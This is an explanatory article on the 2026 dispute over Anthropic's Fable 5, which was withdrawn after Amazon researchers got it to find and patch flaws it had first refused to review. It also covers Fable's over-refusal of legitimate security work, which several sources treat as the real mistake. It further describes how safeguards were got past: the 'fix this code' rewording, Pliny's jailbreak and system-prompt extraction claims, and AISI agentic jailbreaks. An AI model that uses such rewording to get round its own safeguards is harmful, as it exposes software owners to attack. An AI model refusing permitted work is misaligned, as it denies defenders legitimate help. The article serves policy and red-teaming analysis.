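Some critics of the government still think Anthropic should have withdrawn the model at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, dismisses the reported jailbreak in *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026) as the system working as intended. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have complied first and disputed the reasons afterwards, to set a precedent for companies to follow when the government has a better reason to ask. Anthropic objected that making it a general standard to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

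### Disagreements over Amazon's role and the government's reasons

It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem in a phone call with the White House. Mowshowitz cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. He also cites an anonymous source of his own, who says that the White House asked Amazon to test the model. If that source is right, the request would help explain why Amazon brought officials a finding so damaging to Anthropic, a company it had invested in.

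Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details of those discussions.

Accounts of how many people had found bypasses also conflict. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. CyberScoop mentions reports from Amazon and one other security researcher. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. Axios reports that five or more other companies called officials, but some may have been passing on Amazon's result or expressing concern rather than reporting a bypass of their own. CNAS doesn't name the other companies, so the claim of several independent discoveries is weakly supported.

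Officials may have had reasons besides the Amazon paper. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Mowshowitz, citing The Verge, writes that the suspicion came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials worried about prompts bypassing safeguards against both biological weapons and cyberattacks. Moussouris's description of the test does not mention biology.

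Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the department's official explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

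An administration official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because rival models were not national security threats. The official's reasoning was that none surpassed the level Mythos had set. This explains why the government might treat a bypass of Fable more severely than the same bypass of a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the Amazon technique gave anyone Mythos-level help.

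### What Anthropic disclosed on 12 June and on 30 June

In its first statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass.

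"Previously known" fits the open-source flaws, which had CVE numbers, but fits the planted ones less well because only the testers knew about them. Either Anthropic used the phrase loosely or the demonstration it reviewed didn't include the planted code.

On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had left this out. The company said that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, and that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work.

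The two statements are consistent, but in the first Anthropic reported only that the model found flaws and didn't mention exploit code. This omission made the bypass look milder, because exploit code is closer to what Fable's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic may not have had all the evidence on the first evening, since it wrote the statement within hours of receiving the order and later spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon.

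The exploit demonstration may also be one of the test scripts in Moussouris's account. To check that a security patch works, a programmer often writes a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, and such a test is itself a simple demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the code came from patch testing, and Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit.

### The open letter

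On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals sent Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* identifies the letter's organiser as Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the startup Corridor. TechCrunch counted 76 signatures, and Kahn soon put the number at about 100, including employees of Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom.

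The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and explain its reasoning. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were improving quickly. They also denied that Fable offered a unique advantage, since AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year". They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They recalled that the safeguards had blocked so much ordinary work on launch day that security workers joked about them.

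The letter is good evidence of what defenders thought they were losing, but weaker evidence about the Amazon test, because Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. They knew about the technique only from her, Anthropic or the press.

The signatories' argument also differs from Anthropic's. The company maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable is safe because its safeguards withhold those skills. If it is right about Mythos, a bypass that removed the safeguards would matter a great deal, and the case for lifting the order depends on how little this one made available. The signatories' argument implies that even a complete bypass would give attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

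Some opponents of the order still saw a role for government restrictions on AI models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told CyberScoop that restricting the export of an advanced model may sometimes be justified, but that the government needs clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

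### The return of the models

Mythos 5 became available again first, although it has fewer safeguards. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it, without a licence, to approved organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. This order makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, since it could vet listed organisations but not the general public.

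The controls on both models ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal. Mythos 5 was then still available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the department because Kessler later named CAISI when a member asked who had assessed the risk. But the researchers may have formed their view after the order, and the public knows of it only through Anthropic.

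Amazon publicly supported the return. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote in its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections. In her view, their most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She didn't discuss the June test or say whether Amazon had considered the result dangerous.

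### What remains unpublished

Amazon's paper is not public, so few people know how many flaws Fable found or how many of them were planted. Anthropic wrote of "a small number" in its first statement and "a number" in its later one. The public record also lacks the prompts, the number of attempts, the amount of human work behind the test scripts and the identity of the flaw that Fable showed how to exploit. Moussouris reports that Fable refused the request for a security review, but not how Mythos and Opus responded to it.

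Lutnick didn't explain the threat in his first letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and the risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned is not public. It is also unclear what persuaded the department to relent. Axios noted after the letter of 26 June that nobody had explained how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The new classifier that Anthropic described four days later is at best part of the answer, because Mythos 5 had already returned without Fable's safety classifiers.

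## What counts as a bypass

Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, but when the Amazon researchers asked it to fix the code, it found flaws and patched them. People who accept this description still disagree about whether the researchers bypassed a safeguard, partly because they define "bypass" differently.

Under an intent definition, a bypass makes a model do something its developer meant to block. Anthropic's account of its safeguards, published after Fable 5 returned, uses this definition when it describes jailbreaks as unblocking behaviours "we seek to prevent". Under a blocking definition, a bypass makes a model do something its safeguards normally stop, whatever the developer intended. CNAS uses this definition when it describes a jailbreak as added text that gets a model to answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse.

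Under a harm definition, an attack counts as a bypass only if the model gives help that is actually dangerous. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a version of this definition from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said a true jailbreak must both get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons.

If someone rewords a request and gets a dangerous new piece of ransomware, that is a bypass under all three definitions. The definitions give different results when a refused request succeeds after rewording but the answer is harmless. That is a bypass under the blocking definition but not under the harm definition. Under the intent definition, it depends on why the model refused. If the refusal was a false positive, the rewording only got around a mistake, so it isn't a bypass.

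The blocking definition is also less clear than it looks. In CNAS's example, the attacker keeps the forbidden question and adds text around it, whereas Amazon's researchers replaced the question with a request to fix code. Fable normally agrees to such requests, so nothing unusual happened if we judge by the request, but the result gave the researchers information about security flaws that the model had just declined to look for.

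Many commentators mix the definitions. Kahn calls the technique a jailbreak but adds that it did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack without human help. According to CyberScoop, the signatories of the June open letter questioned whether the findings would even qualify as offensive capabilities. Both can be right, since Kahn is describing a refusal that failed and the signatories are describing how little came of it.

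### What Anthropic meant to block

Applying the intent definition requires some record of what the developer intended. For Fable 5, the fullest record is the list of four categories that Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
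| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

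Anthropic prohibits the first group because it helps attackers far more than defenders, though defenders regularly use some of the same techniques. High-risk work is also routine for security professionals. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which prevents some useful work.

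"Fix this code" is benign if the flaws are simple or someone has already identified them. "Review this code for security issues" is low-risk if other tools can find the flaws, and high-risk if they can't. The category therefore depends on the code as well as the request. A classifier can't determine from the wording how subtle the flaws are, and often the user doesn't know either. Blocking most security review requests is one way to handle this uncertainty, but repair requests raise the same problem, because fixing a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find requires the kind of search that Anthropic wants to block.

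Amazon's open-source samples contained flaws with CVE numbers, so those flaws count as already identified. The planted flaws count as benign only if they were simple, as Anthropic says they were. In its redeployment post, Anthropic called the whole finding a "borderline case" and placed it inside the safety margin.

This classification is less convincing because Anthropic published the categories after the dispute, when it already knew which result they would have to cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, describes the blocks as targeting potentially harmful offensive uses, including dual-use activities, and recommends Opus 4.8 for that work. Finding flaws is dual use, so a reader at launch could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to block it. But Anthropic had also said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes stop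 benign requests, so it did not invent the margin afterwards to excuse the Amazon result.

Anthropic later changed what it permits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the new model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for all users. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, and its safety margin is wider, but Anthropic no longer intends to block plain requests to review code. Under the intent definition, the same finding could therefore be a bypass in June and ordinary use in September. A developer is entitled to change its policy, but this also lets it reclassify a bypass as permitted use.

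### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they get past the classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the safety margin, or sometimes gets an ambiguous request through, but clearly harmful behaviours stay blocked. A narrow harmful jailbreak is the next grade, and Anthropic usually rates it as low to moderate severity because it leaves the attacker with few options. The most serious grade is a universal jailbreak.

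On 30 June Anthropic wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. The patches in the Amazon report fit that description, but the one demonstration of an exploit doesn't fit as well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak when judged by what the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic discounted it mainly because every other model it tested could write the same code, which is an argument about harm.

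Before launch, Anthropic had used a different standard. It gave testers offensive tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. If a tester completed one, it counted as a jailbreak even though weaker models could do the same. This was sensible, because a task too hard for the model would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. Under this standard, a jailbreak still counts if other models can do the same task, though their ability to do it is a reason to call the jailbreak less serious.

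Sources also differ on what "universal" covers. CNAS applies it to text that works on many different requests, which may be in unrelated fields. The Fable 5 system card calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks at once, and task-specific if it unblocks a single task. A technique that worked on a third of the tasks would fit neither of the card's definitions. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but testers could still have found serious ones that were not universal.

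The UK AI Security Institute had come closer than that statement suggests. According to the institute's statement in the system card, its testers needed only "a few hours" to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single offensive questions, in areas including vulnerability discovery and exploitation. After about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps with its tools. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long task and were still working on this when Fable came out.

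CNAS reports that the institute extended its jailbreak to agentic work "within days". This is accurate but omits the qualifier "sometimes" and the failure to complete long tasks reliably. Anthropic's phrase omits more, because a reader would not guess from it that one approach had worked in several areas of offensive security. The institute's result is hard to call minor, since Anthropic itself classifies exploitation as high-risk. Perhaps Anthropic meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch, or judged the answers too shallow to matter.

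Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did not last that long on single questions, but they did better on long tasks, which matter more for a real intrusion. The institute warned against using the times it recorded to rank Fable against other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Other testers had less success, mostly working against Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. However, contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker could. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent five days adapting an earlier method to the launch safeguards and then got the model to exploit a flaw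 in the Firefox browser, which is a narrow harmful jailbreak in Anthropic's terms.

### Two arguments about "fix this code"

Moussouris argues on Luta Security's site that the Amazon technique was not a bypass. She says that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, that they need AI to help with all of it, and that the researchers asked for this kind of work. She told Axios that finding flaws in response to such questions is exactly what the model was intended to do. Her argument also assumes, without saying so, that a bypass must get a model to do something it is not supposed to do.

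The refusal is a problem for this argument, because if Fable was supposed to help find flaws, it should have reviewed the code when the researchers first asked. Moussouris's case is strongest when read as a claim that the refusal was the mistake, and Anthropic's September policy change gives that claim some support.

Work can be valuable to defenders and still involve a bypass. Penetration testers break into networks with their clients' permission, and Anthropic deliberately blocks that work. If a tester reworded a refused request and got Fable to break into a network, most people would call it a bypass, even if the job was legitimate. Moussouris's argument therefore also depends on the claim that fixing code helps defenders much more than attackers. Anthropic partly supports this claim by citing the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does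 more good than harm. But that view applies only to flaws that are disclosed, and an attacker who finds a flaw will keep it secret.

The opposing argument is that the safeguard failed because it reacted to the wording of a request, when it should have controlled what the model does. Fable refused to look for security flaws in the code. The same user then asked it to fix the same code, which required finding the flaws first. On this view, the failure isn't excused by how simple the flaws were, because the testers chose the code. In *The Once and Future Fable 3*, Mowshowitz compares this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, where the escape is still the worrying part.

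Mowshowitz would accept this reasoning in many other cases but denies that anything went wrong here, and proposes an experiment for anyone who disagrees. It would use a real program with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the program through Fable with the Amazon technique, to see whether they do better than people using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

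The experiment would test the weakest step in the opposing argument, the inference from one request getting through to a general failure of the safeguards. A request that slips through the safety margin may still be far from anything dangerous. If Fable's classifiers let through every repair request, whatever the code contains, the safeguards have failed generally. If the classifiers stop the model once it starts work on a subtle flaw, the researchers only got past the safety margin. The classifiers could step in at that point because the first check on Fable's traffic is a probe that reads the model's internal activity as well as the user's words. Anthropic's comparison with other models didn't settle the matter, because it used the flaws in Amazon's report.

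Now suppose the user types the same words but attaches a program belonging to a company they plan to attack. The harm may be much greater, since comparing the repaired version with the original can reveal a flaw that the company hasn't patched. The verdict under the blocking definition doesn't change, because the classifiers receive the same text. The intent definition doesn't clearly separate the cases either. Anthropic's benign category doesn't mention who owns the code, and programmers often fix open-source code written by other people. Moussouris can no longer say that a defender is asking, although the request looks just as defensive.

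Scale Labs makes the same point from the defenders' side in an analysis of 2,390 real interactions from a US student cyber-defence competition. It notes that attackers and defenders use the same tools and technical language, so a single prompt rarely shows which of them is asking. A classifier that sees only the prompt and the code must therefore allow both or block both. This gives a developer a reason to block some repairs, but it doesn't show that the safeguard malfunctioned when it allowed one.

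In another variation, Fable fixes the code and the user then asks for an exploit for the flaw. If Fable writes one, this is a bypass under both the intent and the blocking definitions, because exploit development is high-risk work that the classifiers are meant to stop. Moussouris's defence doesn't cover this, since the work she describes ends with tests that confirm the patch. Under the harm definition, it still might not count as a bypass, because even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report.

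If Fable refuses to write the exploit, the opposing argument is weaker, because the safeguards held at the more dangerous step. But the user would still know where the flaw was and could take that information to a model with looser safeguards.

### Pliny's claimed jailbreak

Like Amazon's researchers, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed success. Pliny, who has a reputation for jailbreaking models, announced on X shortly after Fable's release that they had "liberated" it. They said they had used several AI agents to prompt the model and had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what they said was Fable's system prompt.

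Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable's safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model to keep answering after it refused in conversation, which is a well-known limitation of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst risks run separately, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

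The point about the classifiers is technically sound. It may also explain where the answers from other models came from, since a blocked request normally passes to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic didn't say whether this had happened. But refusal training is itself one of the safeguards in Anthropic's "defense in depth". If Fable answered questions it had just refused, Pliny got past that layer, which is a bypass under the blocking definition. Anthropic's denial holds only under its stricter definition, in which a bypass must both beat the classifiers and involve meaningful harm.

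Both sides have little evidence. Screenshots can't prove which model wrote an answer, and only Anthropic could check its logs. The system prompt matters least, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Some of these disputes arise because the single label "jailbreak" covers both what the user asked for and what the model gave. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers and other clients, scores the two separately.

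Graders judge the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look malicious, and a harmless answer can have the opposite effect. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, but one who receives working code only has to find a target.

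The two scores together give a severity of medium, high or critical. If the request is clearly harmful, even a little help counts as a failure. A model that produces a working scanner gets a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so a tool given out in three harmless-looking pieces still counts. They also ignore cover stories, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

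Under this scheme, Fable's refusal to review the code would probably count as a failure, and the patches would not. The exploit demonstration could count against Fable even though the request was defensive, because a model can fail by answering a defensive question with working attack code. The scheme handles ownership less well. If the user attaches someone else's program without saying so, graders reading the prompt know no more about who owns it than a classifier does.

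In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers, counting one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

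In these percentages, a minor violation counts as much as a critical one. Each test was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, which is how attackers use them. The UK institute's experience with Fable suggests that results for single questions may not carry over to long tasks. Even so, the gap between 44% and 1% is too large to dismiss. It means that an attacker refused by one model can often get an answer from another, which affects how much the attacker gains by bypassing the stricter model.

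Oathout and colleagues also advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no such agreement in June, and Anthropic published its four categories only after the government had taken Fable offline and then allowed it back.

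## What a finding of only known software vulnerabilities shows

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June 2026 rested mainly on what the bypass had exposed. The argument is that the bypass exposed only known software flaws, which weaker, publicly available models also find. On this argument, attackers gained nothing, so the safeguard did not fail in a way that matters.

The statements about the flaws and the weaker models are factual claims that outsiders could check if they had the Amazon paper. The two conclusions are inferences that need further support, so a reader can accept every fact Anthropic reported and still not know whether the bypass was dangerous.

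Anthropic made a narrower claim than this on 12 June, when it wrote that the potential jailbreaks it had heard of gave either benign answers or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift" (capability gain). A bypass could help a beginner a good deal without giving anyone a skill that only Mythos has.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

On 30 June Anthropic published a fuller comparison. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. It named eight models: Kimi K2.7, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4), and five of its own, which were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and versions 4.6 to 4.8 of Opus.

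Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 are the most informative models on the list. If even Haiku could produce the demonstration, it can't have required much skill. Kimi is foreign, and Moussouris points out on Luta Security's site that US export controls cannot restrict foreign models. An attacker who lost access to Fable because of the order could have used Kimi to produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model, what prompts it used, or how many false alarms the models raised. It wrote that "many" models found the flaws but that "every" model produced the exploit, so some models may have failed to find the flaws. On 12 June it said that other models needed no bypass to find the flaws, but it doesn't say whether they needed one to produce the exploit. If Opus 4.8 wrote the exploit only with its safeguards off, an ordinary attacker couldn't count on getting it from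 Opus.

The number of runs matters because a model that "could" find a flaw might find it rarely or every time. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding it at least once in twenty runs, but a model that finds it every time is much more useful to an attacker.

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. A small Qwen model fully succeeded in 25 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85. A tester who ran each of these two models once would see no difference between them about a third of the time, because both would succeed or both would fail.

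Those models are old and the server was easy to attack, but newer models differ in the same way. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran three Anthropic models 50 times on each of 18 patched Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in every run, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Part of a stronger model's advantage is reliability, which a list of what each model could do doesn't show.

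### What known and planted flaws can measure

A positive control is a test sample whose right answer the tester already knows. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs a sample known to contain the virus, because a negative result on that sample means the equipment isn't working. Flaws with CVE numbers and planted flaws serve the same purpose when researchers test a model on code. They know how many of these flaws the code contains, so they can calculate what share the model found.

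For its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated security systems, the US defence research agency DARPA inserted 70 synthetic vulnerabilities into 54 million lines of code. The competitors' systems found 54 of them, or 77%, and patched 43. According to DARPA's official results, they also found 18 real vulnerabilities. No one can calculate what percentage of the real vulnerabilities that was, because the total is unknown.

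The contest could produce new findings because the systems searched a lot of real software. Suppose that Amazon's code samples contained k unknown flaws besides the recorded and planted ones, and that a model finds each unknown flaw with probability p. If the finds are independent, the probability that the model finds none of them is (1 − p)ᵏ.

When k is zero, that probability is 1 for any p. A mediocre model and a brilliant one would both report only known flaws, so the result would be no evidence of which one the bypass had unlocked. Even if k were 3 and the model could find half of all such flaws, it would find none one time in eight.

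Outsiders don't know how much code the researchers used, so they can't estimate k. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes Moussouris as saying "no new vulnerabilities in real code were discussed" in the paper. Her statement is weaker than saying the models found none. A model that repairs a file may also remove a flaw nobody had noticed, and researchers who check the repair against a list of expected flaws would miss the extra fix.

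Models sometimes exploit flaws other than the ones testers have in mind. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026) report results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in which a model must use a particular flaw to run its own code on a target. Mythos Preview did this in 157 tasks, and the total rises to 226 if break-ins that used a different flaw are included. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of those other flaws were new.

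The finding of only known flaws therefore partly reflects Amazon's test material. It shows that the bypassed model can find known flaws, but not whether it can do more.

### Memory and skill

A model may find a public flaw by remembering it. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, warns that many public CVE examples are probably in models' training data, so high scores on them may reflect memorisation. In the Amazon test, a model that had seen the current version of an open-source project might have reproduced the repaired code without working out what was wrong with the old code.

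It isn't clear how much it helps a model to have seen known flaws in training. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested eight standard models and 15 specially trained variants on 834 samples from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Some samples dated from before 2025 and others from after the models' training data ended. The models gained no measurable advantage on the older flaws, which they may have seen in training. But they made large, systematic errors on both groups, so the result may not hold for a model as capable as Fable, which might make better use of what it had seen.

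A model can't find planted flaws from memory, because it can't have seen them before, but they may be too easy to find. *OpenAnt* cites work on the PrimeVul dataset in which AI detectors did substantially worse on flaws from real projects than on synthetic ones.

Recall also makes Anthropic's comparison harder to interpret. If Fable and Opus 4.8 both remembered the same CVE, their equal results would not show whether they are equally skilled. Equal results on the planted flaws would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report separate figures for those flaws.

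Researchers can test a model on real flaws and still rule out recall by choosing flaws that became public after its training data ended. Whether a flaw counts as "known" depends on the date. Anthropic argues that a jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been alarming, while one that finds it today gives an attacker nothing that an ordinary scanner doesn't. The model does the same thing in both cases. So if a model finds a flaw that became public last month, and had no access to the report, the finding is still worrying, because the model could probably have found the flaw two months ago, when it was a zero-day. Nobody has published the dates of the CVEs in Amazon's test.

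### How weaker models do on harder flaws

Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in the Amazon report. A wider dispute about whether weaker models can match Mythos began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described some of the flaws it had found.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that cheap models can do much of the same work as Mythos Preview. Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. He gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, along with some background on what the function did. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

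*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-security company Semgrep, reports nearly the opposite. Semgrep tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same FreeBSD flaw and on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. It ran each model eight times on each flaw and supplied the entire file. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 runs, and none of those three answers was complete. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run, but Gemini still missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

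The two studies are compatible, because recognising a flaw in a single function is much easier than picking that function out of a long file. Fort says his tests don't show that cheap models can find such flaws from start to finish. He thinks a well-designed system around the model can narrow the search. That may be true for a company with AISLE's expertise, but an attacker without it would get more from a model that can do the whole search.

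False alarms make cheap models less useful still. After a reader objected, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only one model judged it safe every time, and three reported a vulnerability in every run. An attacker who relied on those three would waste a lot of time on flaws that don't exist. Under Anthropic's own guidance on jailbreaks, false alarms are a reason to rate the attacker's gain lower, so Anthropic should also report them for the weaker models it compares with Fable.

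If Amazon's researchers supplied short files with simple flaws, they had already narrowed the search for every model in Anthropic's comparison, so similar results would be expected. In that case, the claim that weaker models find the same flaws is probably true, but it applies only to those flaws. Fable's classifiers are meant to block the search for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and a comparison that uses only easy flaws can't show whether the classifiers do this.

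### Harm from known flaws

Even a bypass that gave access only to known flaws could help attackers, because most attacks that researchers record use flaws already public. Security specialists call these N-days, after the number of days since disclosure.

The number of N-days is growing quickly. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

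Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Garrity's (2026) *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-year review, counts 495 flaws that attackers began to use in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. For 116 of them, the first evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or earlier. The other 379 were already public when the first evidence appeared: 75 for a month or less, 156 for one month to a year, 93 for one to four years, and 55 for more than four years. Some of these attacks may have started earlier unnoticed, so the true share of zero-days is probably somewhat higher.

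Google's researchers use a different count but see a similar pattern. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, not to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public reports than to have it look for new flaws.

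Defenders may have little time to act once a flaw is known. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. Five flaws in the software received CVE numbers on 8 November. Within 24 hours, attackers were using all five against VulnCheck's decoy servers, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days.

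Anthropic called the flaws in the Amazon test "minor", which outsiders can't check without knowing which programs contained them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to patch first, and that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their systems are and how much harm a break-in would do. A modest flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run unpatched may matter more than a severe one in a program few people use.

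These figures don't show that the bypass itself helped attackers. If a flaw has a CVE number, an attacker can usually look up roughly where it is, so gains little when a model finds it again. Turning the flaw into a working exploit is harder, and strong models can help a lot with that. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models, with their safeguards off, the patches for 18 Firefox flaws and 21 Windows flaws. They tested whether each model could trigger a flaw and cause a crash, and then whether it could write a full exploit.

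| Task | Flaws tested | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Run an attacker's code through that engine | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows from an ordinary account | 21 | 0 | 8 |

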